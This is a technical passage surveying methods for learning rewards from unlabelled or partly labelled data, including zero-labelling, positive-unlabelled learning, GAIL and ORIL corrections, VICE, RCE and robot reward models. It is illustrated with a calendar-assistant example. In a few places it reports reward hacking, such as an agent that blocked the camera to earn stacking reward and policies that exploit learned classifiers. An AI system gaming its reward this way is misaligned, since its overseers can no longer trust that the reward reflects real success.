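The bias is harmless when the labelled steps are a random sample of all the steps. Then f is the same everywhere, so counting unlabelled steps as 0 shrinks every average reward by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. If someone checked ten of the 100 calendar attempts at random, they would expect to find two correct drags, two correct form entries and six failures. With the other 90 attempts set to 0, correct drags and correct form entries would both average 0.1, and failures 0. Route B still earns reward because a random check can include it.

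This approach also tends to work well when a small set of excellent labelled data is combined with many mediocre unlabelled recordings. Most steps in those recordings deserve a low reward anyway, so few labels are far wrong. Yu and colleagues add that good unlabelled recordings can also help, even though their labels are less accurate. Offline methods keep the policy close to recorded behaviour, so the policy can benefit when that behaviour is better.

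Long tasks also favour zero labels. The reward bias grows in proportion to H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter, but the sampling error grows with H². The sampling error also falls with the square root of the number of recordings of each state, so if the unlabelled data multiply those recordings by about H², the error shrinks by a factor of about H. This reduction can outweigh the bias.

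Conversely, the bound predicts that counting unlabelled attempts as failures will work poorly when the labelled data are mediocre but already cover the task fairly well, or when there are too few unlabelled recordings to reduce the sampling error much.

### What happened in the experiments

Yu and colleagues tested these predictions on hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They combined 10,000 labelled steps with about a million unlabelled ones, and varied the skill of the policies that produced each set.

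| Labelled steps | Unlabelled steps | Labelled only | Zero labels | Zero labels, reweighted | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
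| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Giving every unlabelled step a reward of zero beat training on the labelled steps alone in five of the seven combinations of labelled and unlabelled data. It did worse in the other two, for different reasons. With expert labelled data and medium unlabelled data, the score fell from 77.1 to 64.8, but true rewards gave almost the same score as zero rewards, so the added data caused the drop. With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, the score was 38.9 with true rewards and only 9.9 with zero rewards, so the zero rewards caused that gap.

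The amount of unlabelled data also mattered. With random labelled steps and expert unlabelled ones, the score was 97.0 with a million unlabelled steps, 81.8 with 100,000, and 10.0 with 10,000. Training with true rewards still scored 71.9 with 10,000 unlabelled steps.

The reweighted variant gives more influence to unlabelled steps whose estimated value is high compared with that of the labelled steps. It scored higher than plain zero labels in six of the seven combinations. On four simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens and closes doors and drawers, it raised average success from 56.4% to 71.2%, compared with 33.4% for labelled data alone. But it doesn't help with a route that was never demonstrated. In theory, the reward bias is smallest when the frequency of each step is proportional to √(d_L · d_π), where d_L is the step's frequency in the labelled data. For a form entry d_L is 0,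 so this weighting would drop route B from the training data altogether.

Yu and colleagues considered whether zero labels work because most unlabelled attempts are failures. In the door and drawer tasks, they found that about 60% of the shared recordings were successes at the task they were shared with, though the rate varied widely between tasks. The recordings came from other tasks, most of which begin with the door and drawer already closed, so 99.2% of them counted as successes at closing the door and 91.6% at closing the drawer. For the two opening tasks, the figures were 47.4% and 0.1%. In a separate set of maze tasks, they were 4.3% and 1.6%, so nearly all the zero labels there were correct.

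Door closing is the clearest test of the method when nearly every zero is wrong. The policy succeeded 12.3% of the time, with a wide margin of error, compared with 48.3% with true rewards and 99.3% for a method that learned a reward model from the labelled data. Yet when Yu and colleagues filtered the shared recordings to vary the share of true successes, the average success rate across all four tasks was 21.4% when 5% of the recordings were successes and 57.4% when 90% were. Zero is the correct reward for a failed recording, but failed recordings contain less behaviour worth learning.

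In most of the other comparisons, zero labels beat learned rewards. Yu and colleagues' explanation, which later work has developed, is that a reward model sometimes overestimates reward and training steers the policy towards those overestimates, whereas a label of 0 can never be too high. The advantage depends on labels being scarce. On hopper with medium unlabelled data, zero labels scored 64.4 and learned rewards 51.7 when there were 10,000 labelled expert steps. With 20,000, the scores were 99.2 and 96.7.

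### When the undemonstrated route is better

None of these benchmarks penalises a policy for ignoring a second good route. If dragging is reliable and always available, ignoring the form does the office no harm. But if the software moves to a phone on which dragging doesn't work, the zero labels will not have trained the policy to save the form, because saved and abandoned forms have the same label.

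Zero labels can also select the worse route on the original computer. The form worked in 20 of 30 attempts, counting the ten unsaved entries as failures. If the other 50 failures were drags that missed their target because the program can't control the drop precisely, dragging worked in 20 of 70 attempts.

| First action | Success rate in the assistant's hands | Average label with zeros | Average with true labels |
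|---|---|---|---|
| Start a drag | 20/70 = 29% | 20/90 = 0.22 | 40/90 = 0.44 |
| Open the form | 20/30 = 67% | 0/30 = 0 | 20/30 = 0.67 |

Counting every unlabelled attempt as a failure makes the drag look better than the form, although the form actually succeeds more often. A policy that follows these labels would choose the drag and succeed about 29% of the time, instead of 67% with the form.

### What work since 2025 has changed

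Researchers still use the method of giving unlabelled attempts zero reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) uses UDS as a baseline, and Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, still call it surprisingly effective despite its bias. Recent research has focused on which attempts should get true labels and what to use instead of a uniform zero.

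Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, kept the zero-filling rule and varied which states got true rewards. In a world of two rooms joined by a doorway, they labelled half of the states. Choosing states at random gave an average return of 0.7, while favouring the states that appeared most often in the data gave 0.2, because it tended to miss the rarely visited doorway. In a grid with a cliff, random choice gave −1,235.8, far worse than the −86.7 from choosing states that the current policy tends to visit. The best selections in their tests included traps and other penalty states early. A label of 0 is cautious only if 0 is the lowest possible reward. If the developer fills in 0 for a trap with a true reward of −100, the trap looks safe.

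Other researchers have replaced the flat zero with a cautious estimate. Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend a 2023 method called Provable Data Sharing, which fits a reward model to the labelled steps and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise uses a lower bound on the reward. In the version that Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva adopt, the label for an unlabelled step is

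max(0, r̂(s, a) − α σ(s, a)),

where r̂ is the model's estimate, σ is its uncertainty about that step, and α (unrelated to the α in the UDS bound) sets how cautious to be. With high probability, this label never exceeds the true reward and falls short of it by at most 2ασ. A step unlike anything in the labelled data still gets 0, as it would under UDS, but the label can rise once the developer has checked a similar step.

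For a simple class of reward functions, Lai and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's shortfall. One part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled trajectories, and another shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabelled ones. Adding a million unlabelled recordings would not reduce the first part, so the number of true labels limits how strong the guarantee can be. The guarantee also assumes that the data cover whatever the policies under consideration might do, which recorded drags alone don't.

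Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva therefore choose which steps to label. Their bound on the shortfall depends on how uncertain the reward model is about the steps that the best policy would take. Nobody knows those steps in advance, so their method, SURE, selects steps that are both uncertain and likely to lead to states with a high estimated value under the current model. Across a range of tasks, it performed nearly as well with few labels as with full labelling. Whether it would pick out a form entry depends on how the developer describes the states. If the description includes the meeting's final date, saving the form leads to the same high-value state as dragging the meeting, which makes the form entry a good candidate for labelling. If it includes only the pointer's movements, saving the form doesn't lead to a state that already has a high estimated value.

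If the agent can still practise, unlabelled attempts can be given an optimistic reward instead. *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration* (Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding a bonus for unfamiliar states to a reward model's estimate. The agent then tries what looks promising and learns the true reward from the environment. The method outperformed earlier ones across 42 tasks in which rewards are rare. Under this rule, an unfamiliar form entry would start with a high label and, if it failed, lose it after some trials. This correction requires the environment to return a true reward, and the calendar task's environment does not.

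## Treating unlabelled attempts as a mixture of successes and failures

Positive-unlabelled learning treats the unlabelled attempts as a mixture of successes and failures without labelling them individually, so it doesn't mark successes as failures. In its most common form, it needs only the share of successes in the mixture, called the class prior η. For the calendar assistant, η is 0.4.

Correct demonstrations alone cannot rule out a reward that accepts everything, but unlabelled attempts can help. In 2002, Liu and colleagues proposed choosing, from the candidate rewards that accept every demonstration, the one that accepts the fewest unlabelled attempts. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) restates this rule. Suppose half of the calendar demonstrations are drags (route A) and half are form entries (route B). The rule excludes the drag-only reward because it rejects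 half of the demonstrations. The either-route reward accepts 40 of the 100 unlabelled attempts, while a reward that accepts everything accepts all 100, so the rule selects the either-route reward.

This rule's guarantee holds only if the demonstrations are a random sample of all successes. If every demonstration uses a drag, the drag-only reward accepts only 20 unlabelled attempts, and the rule selects it instead. The later neural-network methods rely on the same assumption.

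### Measuring the loss on failures without any failures

Let D be the classifier's score for an attempt, from 0 (failure) to 1 (success), the reverse of Ho and Ermon's convention. The loss, which training minimises, is −log D for labelling an attempt a success and −log(1 − D) for labelling it a failure. In Xu and Denil's notation, R¹ is the average loss when everything in a set is labelled a success, and R⁰ is the average loss when everything in it is labelled a failure. The sets are the demonstrations P, the failures N and the unlabelled attempts U.

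If somebody had picked out the failures, the classifier's expected loss, or risk, would be

η R¹(P) + (1 − η) R⁰(N).

The factors η and 1 − η make successes and failures count in proportion to how often they occur. Nobody has picked out N, but U contains successes and failures in those same proportions, so

R⁰(U) = η R⁰(P) + (1 − η) R⁰(N).

This step assumes that the demonstrations look like the successes hidden in U. Rearranging gives

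(1 − η) R⁰(N) = R⁰(U) − η R⁰(P).

In other words, label everything in U a failure, then subtract the part of the cost that comes from successes, using the demonstrations to estimate it. Putting this into the first formula gives the positive-unlabelled risk,

η R¹(P) + R⁰(U) − η R⁰(P),

which a developer can compute without a single known failure. The identity comes from work by du Plessis and colleagues in 2014.

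This example reuses the 100 calendar attempts, with demonstrations split evenly between the two routes. For each group, the weight on success is η times the group's share of the demonstrations, and the weight on failure is the group's share of the unlabelled attempts minus the weight on success. The last column shows the best score if the classifier can score each group separately.

| Attempts | Share of U | Share of P | Weight on success | Weight on failure | Best score |
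|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drags (A) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 | 1 |
| Correct form entries (B) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 | 1 |
| Failures (C) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The subtraction has cancelled every wrong label.

### A floor under the estimate

A real average loss cannot be negative, but the estimate R⁰(U) − η R⁰(P) can be. A large network can memorise the demonstrations and give each of them a score very close to 1. The cost of labelling them failures is then enormous, and subtracting it drives the estimate far below zero, although the classifier has learned nothing more about failures. Kiryo and colleagues dealt with this in 2017 by putting a floor under the estimate:

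η R¹(P) + max(−β, R⁰(U) − η R⁰(P)).

Here β is zero or a small positive number that allows for noise when training uses a few examples at a time. If the difference falls below −β, the algorithm takes a step that raises it again. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, use the absolute value of the difference instead. This makes the special step unnecessary, and they report similar or slightly better accuracy.

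These formulas are a safer starting point for implementing the method than the first version of Xu and Denil's paper, which swaps the expert's and the agent's averages when it writes the loss in GAIL's notation. The published version corrects the error.

### GAIL with the correction

Xu and Denil replaced the loss of GAIL's discriminator with the non-negative estimator, using the expert's demonstrations as positive examples and the agent's stored attempts as unlabelled ones. The discriminator is then trained to separate success from failure instead of the agent from the expert.

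The experiments used three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one. A trained expert policy supplied 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting, and 200 for stacking. The discriminator received only camera images. Each result was an average over five runs.

On walking, every method came close to the expert. On lifting, the original GAIL failed to learn. GAIL worked once Xu and Denil randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the discriminator's images, but the corrected version learned faster and nearly matched the expert. On stacking, the corrected version fell short of the expert but was far ahead of GAIL at its peak.

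To find out why, Xu and Denil tracked what each discriminator classified as success during training on the lifting task. Both rejected nearly all of a set of known failures and accepted the demonstrations in their training data. The corrected discriminator also accepted all of the held-out expert demonstrations throughout training. GAIL's discriminator accepted fewer and fewer of them, which suggests that it was memorising particular recordings.

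The corrected discriminator also accepted a larger share of the agent's attempts as the agent improved, and the share levelled off at about η. Xu and Denil count this in the discriminator's favour, but it is weak evidence that the discriminator accepted the right attempts. As they say elsewhere in the paper, training with this loss in itself pushes the discriminator towards accepting a certain share of the unlabelled data.

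In a harder version of the lifting task, the other objects on the tray were cubes in the demonstrations and longer blocks during practice. A discriminator could identify the expert's images from that difference alone, without using the banana. The corrected methods again beat the uncorrected ones. Still, the published paper reports that performance on the arm tasks eventually levelled off and declined, so the correction reduces memorisation without eliminating it.

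Xu and Denil also used the estimator to decide when to trust a reward model trained on scored states. The scored states serve as P and the agent's states as U, and the agent gets no reward in a state where D is 0.5 or less. Without this filter, an agent learned to earn reward on the stacking task by blocking the camera's view of all the objects. The filter suppressed that reward, but it would also suppress the reward for a form entry if none of the scored states looked like a form entry.

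### The same correction on stored recordings

In 2020, Żołna and colleagues applied the idea to stored recordings. Their system, ORIL (offline reinforced imitation learning), trains a reward model on the demonstrations and half of the unlabelled recordings. It then scores all the recordings with that model and uses the scores as rewards for offline reinforcement learning. There, the policy copies a recorded action only if that action has a higher estimated value than the one the policy would have taken.

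ORIL was tested on four robot-arm tasks, with 161 to 298 demonstrations each, and nine control tasks, with 1 to 53 each. The table shows average returns on two of the arm tasks.

| Training method | Sliding | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Copy all recordings | 103 | 210 |
| Reward 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the rest | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward without the correction | 173 | 232 |
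| Learned reward with the correction (ORIL) | 214 | 257 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

The correction raised the score on three of the four arm tasks, including by 41 points on sliding and 25 on stacking. ORIL beat copying on all four, but on sliding it reached only about two-thirds of the score achieved with true rewards.

Fixed rewards of 1 and 0 did much worse here than zero labels did in Yu and colleagues' experiments. A likely reason is that this version gave 1 to every moment of a demonstration and 0 to every moment of the other recordings. The opening moments, before the arm has done anything, look the same in both but got opposite labels. By contrast, the labelled steps in Yu and colleagues' experiments had true rewards.

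On the nine control tasks, ORIL was clearly best on five, about level with copying everything on three, and behind on one. It also coped better with bad data. When Żołna and colleagues doubled the recordings of a walking task by adding only poor attempts, ORIL's score rose from 829 to 836, while the score from copying everything fell from 396 to 248. On a simulated humanoid running task, however, adding poor attempts cut ORIL's score by 27%.

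These demonstrations were a random sample of the successes, so the results show how well the correction works when its central assumption is true. Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 throughout, although only about a quarter of the arm recordings were successes.

### Choosing and updating the class prior

The effect of a wrong value for η is easiest to see when the demonstrations represent all successes. If the developer enters a value h that is smaller than the true share η, the best score for a success drops from 1 to h/η. For example, if the calendar assistant improves until 80% of its attempts succeed but the developer leaves the value at 0.4, correct attempts score only 0.5. If the value is too high, the formula subtracts more loss than the successes contributed, which allows the classifier to accept failures.

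Xu and Denil saw both effects on the lifting task. The discriminator tended to classify everything as a failure when η was low and as a success when η was high. At η = 0.5, it classified the held-out demonstrations and the known failures correctly, and the policy performed best.

An agent's success rate rises as it learns, so η should rise too. If the stored attempts include old ones, η should match the success rate across all of them, which lags behind the agent's current rate. Xu and Denil acknowledge this but keep η fixed for each task, and they suspect that the changing data contributed to the late decline in performance.

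They found their values by search: 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. Stacking, the hardest task, got the highest value, so the search probably found the values that trained best rather than the actual share of successes. Such a search also requires a way to compare the finished policies, which a developer with no success labels may not have.

The exact value of η matters less in some settings. Yan, Schwing and Wang fixed it at 0.2 in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* and found their results were not sensitive to it. About 17% of the steps in their standard data came from expert recordings, so 0.2 was close to the true value.

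*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) notes that η can also be estimated from the demonstrations and the unlabelled attempts. One way uses the identity above. A group's share of the failures cannot be negative, so η is at most the group's share of U divided by its share of P. The smallest such ratio is an upper limit on η, and it equals η if at least one kind of demonstrated success never occurs among the failures. If the demonstrations are split evenly between the two routes, the ratio for drags is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, which is the true value of η. If all the demonstrations are drags, the ratio is 0.2/1, or half the true value, because the estimate leaves out the form entries.

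Checking a random sample of attempts by hand avoids this problem, because it doesn't use the demonstrations. With thousands of attempts, checking 100 would put the estimate within about 0.1 of the true share 19 times in 20. The developer could repeat the check as the agent improves.

### When every demonstration takes the same route

Suppose a hand check has given the developer the correct value, η = 0.4, but all the calendar demonstrations are drags.

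| Attempts | Share of U | Share of P | Weight on success | Weight on failure | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drags (A) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 | 1 |
| Correct form entries (B) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Failures (C) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The form entries score 0, the same score they would get if the developer had labelled them failures. The formula subtracts the right total for successes, 0.4, but subtracts all of it from the drags, which make up only 0.2 of the attempts.

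Because drags have a negative weight, the classifier can lower its loss without limit by pushing their scores towards 1. The non-negative estimator prevents this by putting a floor on the loss. Once the loss reaches that floor, the estimator stops lowering the scores of both form entries and failures, so it still does not train the classifier to score form entries above failures.

A negative weight can also be a sign that the demonstrations are missing some kind of success. They are if a trustworthy value of η is larger than the share of attempts that resemble the demonstrations.

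Other versions of positive-unlabelled learning have the same weakness. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a 2008 method by Elkan and Noto that enters each unlabelled example twice, once as a positive and once as a negative. A first classifier's confidence that the example is positive determines the weight of each copy. If that classifier has learned only from drags, it can give the positive copy of a form entry a weight near 0.

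Yan and colleagues add a stage that could make the error worse. They use a first positive-unlabelled classifier to find "safe" failures, the 80% of trajectories with the lowest average scores, and train a second classifier on those. If the first classifier scored drags highest in the calendar example, the 80 "safe" failures would be the 60 actual failures and all 20 correct form entries.

### Correcting demonstrations that favour one route

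A correction is possible if people use the form only occasionally. Suppose 18 of 20 demonstrations are drags and two are form entries, even though the two routes are equally common among successes. With η = 0.4, form entries have a weight of 0.04 on success and 0.16 on failure, so their best score is 0.2.

*PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by weighting each demonstration by 1/e, where e is the propensity score for its route, and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. Here a successful drag was nine times as likely to become a demonstration as a successful form entry, so each form demonstration gets nine times the weight of each drag demonstration. The two routes then have equal total weight, and both score 1.

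The propensity scores are hard to know. If form entries are rare among the demonstrations, people may seldom demonstrate the form or the form may seldom work, and the data alone may not show which. Wang and colleagues estimate the scores with a second neural network and acknowledge that the estimates cannot be completely unbiased. In tests with biased labels, their weights raised the accuracy of the non-negative method from 87.8% to 92.5% on handwritten digits, but only from 69.2% to 69.4% on Alzheimer's data.

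Labels can also be biased because people choose the clearest examples. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) reports good results in a test where the positives that a classifier was most confident about were the most likely to be labelled. But even the least clear positives in that test had about a seventh of the selection weight of the clearest. Reweighting cannot correct for a route with no demonstrations at all.

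Hammoudeh and Lowd show that learning is still possible in that case if the developer has a second set of unlabelled attempts. Suppose an older version of the calendar assistant could only drag. The drag demonstrations represent all of its successes, so ordinary positive-unlabelled learning can identify its failures. The developer can then use those failures as N and reverse the identity:

η R¹(P) = R¹(U) − (1 − η) R¹(N).

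Here P stands for all the successes in the new attempts, including those nobody demonstrated. Whatever remains after subtracting the failures counts as success, so the form entries score 1.

This method requires the failures in both sets to come from the same distribution, but an agent that finds a new way to do a task will often fail in new ways too. In the calendar example, the old assistant could only drag, so it never left a form unsaved. The ten unsaved forms among the new attempts don't resemble the old failures, so the method would accept them too.

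Developers can also make failures from successful recordings. *RoboReward* (2026) does this for robots by pairing a recording with the wrong instruction or cutting it off before the task is finished. Similarly, a recording of a drag that is cut off before the drop is a plausible example of a failed drag. But if all the original recordings are of drags, the failures made from them will be too, and they won't help the classifier tell saved form entries from unsaved ones.

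Some methods learn from unlabelled attempts without deciding which succeeded. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) keeps what the robot observed but replaces its recorded actions with ones from a later policy. It uses a replacement only if several later versions of the policy agree on it, and trains towards a range of actions around it in case it is slightly wrong. On a real tomato-picking task, this raised success from 40% to 80% with the same human corrections.

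### How a classifier can credit a route it has not seen

The calendar tables assume that the classifier can score drags and form entries separately. In practice, its score for a form entry also depends on how similarly it represents the two routes. Xu and Denil observe that the loss encourages the classifier to accept some of the unlabelled data, but that its inductive bias, the way it tends to generalise from its training examples, determines which data it accepts.

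Yang and Pajarinen (2025) take advantage of this in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, using stored recordings to train simulated robots to reach many different goals. A goal that the robot reached later in the same recording is a positive example, and a goal picked at random from the data is unlabelled, because the robot might or might not have been able to reach it. The non-negative classifier's only input is an estimate of how many steps the robot needs to reach the goal, so it can accept a goal that no recording reached from that starting point if the estimate is low enough. Using the classifier to choose training goals improved performance on six manipulation tasks, by nearly 50% on one of them.

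For language models, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, use one answer from a large model as the positive example and several answers from a small model as the unlabelled set. They recognise that some of the small model's answers may be correct in a different way. The small model scores each of its own answers with the large model's answer in view. If r is an answer's score minus the score of the large model's answer, its training weight is proportional to

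σ(γr) · exp(r/τ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and γ and τ control how sharply the weights favour the best answers. This replaces the η-weighted risk with the small model's judgement, so an unfamiliar correct answer gets credit only if the small model recognises it. The weights for each question add up to 1, which means that some answers get positive weight even if all of them are wrong. On writing, mathematics and image captioning, the method beat both imitating the large model and using it as a judge, with no more queries to the large model.

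In the calendar example, the choice of input could solve the problem. If the classifier receives only the date stored on the calendar server, a correct drag and a saved form entry give it the same input. Together they make up 0.4 of the unlabelled attempts and all of the demonstrations, so their weight on failure is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and both score 1 even though nobody demonstrated the form. If the classifier instead receives only the date on the screen, the ten unsaved forms also give it that input. The group then makes up 0.5 of the unlabelled attempts, and all 50 attempts in it score 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, whether or not the assistant saved the change.

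## Recognising success from examples of the end result

If demonstrations only illustrate a goal, the developer can discard the recorded steps and keep only the finished calendars. These examples give no basis for penalising use of the form, and an attempt earns reward for ending in a similar state, whatever steps it took.

Examples of the end result are also easier to collect than demonstrations of how to reach it, because a person can often arrange the finished state by hand. Eysenbach (2021) adds in *Recursive Classification* that even someone who is bad at the task can supply examples by picking out the few moments when they happened to solve it.

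### Rewarding an event

The simplest approach is to train a classifier to separate the example results from states that a random policy reaches, then use the classifier's output as the reward. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) warns that an agent can learn to exploit such a classifier, just as it can exploit a badly written reward.

Their method, VICE, treats the goal as an event that may happen at any step, and the reward is the logarithm of its probability. The developer chooses when the event should happen. An ALL query asks for it at every step, which suits a task like balancing. An AT query asks for it at one particular step, and an ANY query asks for it at least once. Under ANY, if p is the probability that the event happens now, the chance of success from this step onwards is

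p + (1 − p) × (chance of success from the next step onwards).

If the event has a probability of 0.2 now and 0.5 later, the probability that it happens at least once is 0.6. In the calendar example, an ANY query would count it as a success if the assistant moved the meeting to Thursday and then back to Tuesday, so an AT query for the final step fits better.

VICE learns the event's probability by alternating between two updates. It trains a discriminator to tell the example states from the current policy's attempts, then trains the policy on the result. The discriminator has the form

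D(s, a) = p_θ(s, a) / (p_θ(s, a) + π(a | s)),

where p_θ is the learned model of success and π is the policy. The reward, log D − log(1 − D), works out as log p_θ(s, a) − log π(a | s). The first term favours states like the examples, and the second favours varied actions. If the policy finds a state that fools the discriminator, that state soon appears among the negatives. As in GAIL, however, the negatives also include the agent's real successes.

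In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a point three metres away, with 500 example states to define the goal. Under an ALL query, it finished an average of 2.71 metres from the goal with the fixed classifier, 1.61 with a true reward (1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere) and 0.64 with VICE. VICE also beat the true reward when a robot arm had to push a cylinder into place. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a shaping effect, in which the learned probability can rise as the robot gets closer, while the true reward stays at 0 until it arrives.

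### Labelling a step by what follows it

*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) removes the separate reward model. Its method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains a classifier C(s, a) to predict whether taking action a in state s will lead to success later. The objective is to maximise the probability that a future state solves the task, with states further in the future counting for less.

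Nobody has recorded which steps led to success, so RCE infers a label for each step from the classifier's prediction at the next one. Let w be the classifier's odds of success at the next step, C/(1 − C), and let γ be the discount. Example states get a label of 1, while an unlabelled step gets

y = γw / (1 + γw).

If γ is 0.9 and the odds at the next step are 0.5, the label is 0.45/1.45, or about 0.31. Repeating this passes credit backwards from the examples. In the calendar task, pressing "save" leads to a state like the examples, so it gets a high label, and filling in the form gets some credit for leading to that step. Closing the form without saving gets little credit. The classifier can learn this from the assistant's own attempts, without a demonstration of how to use the form, as long as the state includes the date stored on the server.

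The examples alone do not determine how likely each result is to count as success. Eysenbach and colleagues write that probability as

p(success | s) = p_U(s | success) · p_U(success) / p_U(s),

where p_U describes the states that the user visited. The denominator is unknown, so RCE assumes that the user visited each state as often as it appears in the agent's data. Suppose 90% of the finished calendars show the meeting on Thursday morning and 10% on Thursday afternoon, because the office prefers mornings, but the assistant's attempts reach the two equally often. RCE would estimate that a morning slot is nine times as likely to count, although the instruction allows both. If no example shows an evening slot, its estimated probability is zero unless the network generalises from the others.

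The paper also analyses a version that assumes the worst case for how often the user visited each state. Under that assumption, the agent's best policy is to try to reach many of the example results, not just the easiest ones. This version protects against a few mislabelled examples, but it still gives no direct credit for a result that no example shows.

RCE's experiments included seven simulated manipulation tasks, each with 200 examples of the finished state. On all seven, it beat five other methods, including VICE, SQIL and the positive-unlabelled methods of Xu and Denil and of Żołna and colleagues. None of the five made any progress at picking objects from a bin or hammering a nail, though some were designed to learn from full demonstrations rather than from finished states alone. RCE fails when given full demonstrations, in which most states do not solve the task.

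In another experiment, the robot had to reach for an object whose size changed with every attempt, so it could never reproduce any of the example images exactly. RCE still learned the task. But Eysenbach and colleagues report that the classifier's predictions are poorly calibrated, so it may not reliably verify other agents' attempts even if RCE learns a good policy.

### Learning when success begins

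A developer who has full demonstrations can still train a classifier to recognise results, but must first work out which frames show them. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues start by labelling each demonstration frame 0 up to a fixed time and 1 after it, and every frame of the unlabelled recordings 0. To refine these labels, they split the recordings into two halves, train a classifier on each, and use each classifier to relabel the other half. They then train new classifiers on the new labels and repeat.

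On four simulated robot-arm tasks, with 181 to 371 demonstrations each, the refined method was consistently among the best of those that used no frame-by-frame labels. Copying the demonstrations reached only a third to two-thirds of the score with true rewards. When people marked the successful frames in each demonstration, 16 to 47 demonstrations were enough for similar results. However, choosing between reward models took labels for a further 59 to 101 recordings per task, so the coarse labels were not the only human input.

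Some reward models with poor classification scores still trained useful policies, but this depended on the training algorithm. The main algorithm used rewards to decide which recorded actions to copy, which kept the policy close to the data. A second algorithm reached reasonable scores on two of the four tasks when trained with true rewards, but failed on all four with a learned reward.

### Asking a vision-language model whether the task is done

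The detectors described so far learn one task at a time. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) instead fine-tuned Flamingo, a model pretrained on images and text, to answer questions such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" from short video clips. The paper compared it with specialised detectors built for each setting. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on successes and failures, so guessing scores 50%. It shows the gear on which the specialised detector lost the most accuracy.

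| Test | Specialised detector | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated house: familiar tasks, unseen recordings | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Simulated house: familiar tasks, new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| Simulated house: new tasks, new agents | 49.9% | 59.3% |
| Inserting a large gear: familiar camera | 99.1% | 95.0% |
| Inserting a large gear: new camera angle | 50.9% | 89.7% |
| Inserting a large gear: extra objects in view | 71.8% | 90.6% |

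The test with new agents is the closest to the calendar problem, because those agents may solve a familiar task in a way that is absent from the training data. Neither detector lost accuracy on this test, which is encouraging, but Du and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for successes achieved in a new way. New tasks were much harder, and so were videos of people doing everyday jobs. Flamingo was 99% accurate on the training videos of these jobs but 62% accurate on unseen ones.

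### General-purpose reward models for robots

Researchers have since trained reward models that each cover many robots and tasks. *RoboReward* uses 45,000 scored episodes to train models that grade a finished attempt from 1 to 5. In simulation, policies trained with learned grades did better than policies trained with learned success-or-failure labels. More accurate reward models also tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. On a benchmark of 2,831 real-robot episodes, the two RoboReward models ranked first and fourth out of 22. A real robot trained with rewards from the larger model succeeded more often than one trained with rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but less often than one trained with human rewards.

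In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues ran a harder test in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, using 1,117 videos of real robots to test 27 evaluators. They marked when each attempt made progress or suffered a setback. In the table, ranking agreement compares an evaluator's final scores with how complete the task was, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. The other columns show how many setbacks the evaluator detected and how many of its reported setbacks were real.

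| Evaluator | Ranking agreement | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given frames in order | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward (smaller model) | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |
| TOPReward | 0.08 | 50% | 11% |

Judging a finished attempt is evidently a different skill from following it moment by moment. RoboReward missed nearly every setback, but full successes were about twice as common in the tenth of attempts it scored highest as in a random selection. A developer could use its scores to sort thousands of unlabelled recordings. The scores are a weaker basis for rewarding every step, because a policy can learn to collect reward that the evaluator should have withdrawn after a setback.

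Measuring evaluators by whether their scores rise during successful demonstrations hides this weakness. Liang and colleagues point out that an evaluator that reports only elapsed time would get a perfect score on that measure without using the video.

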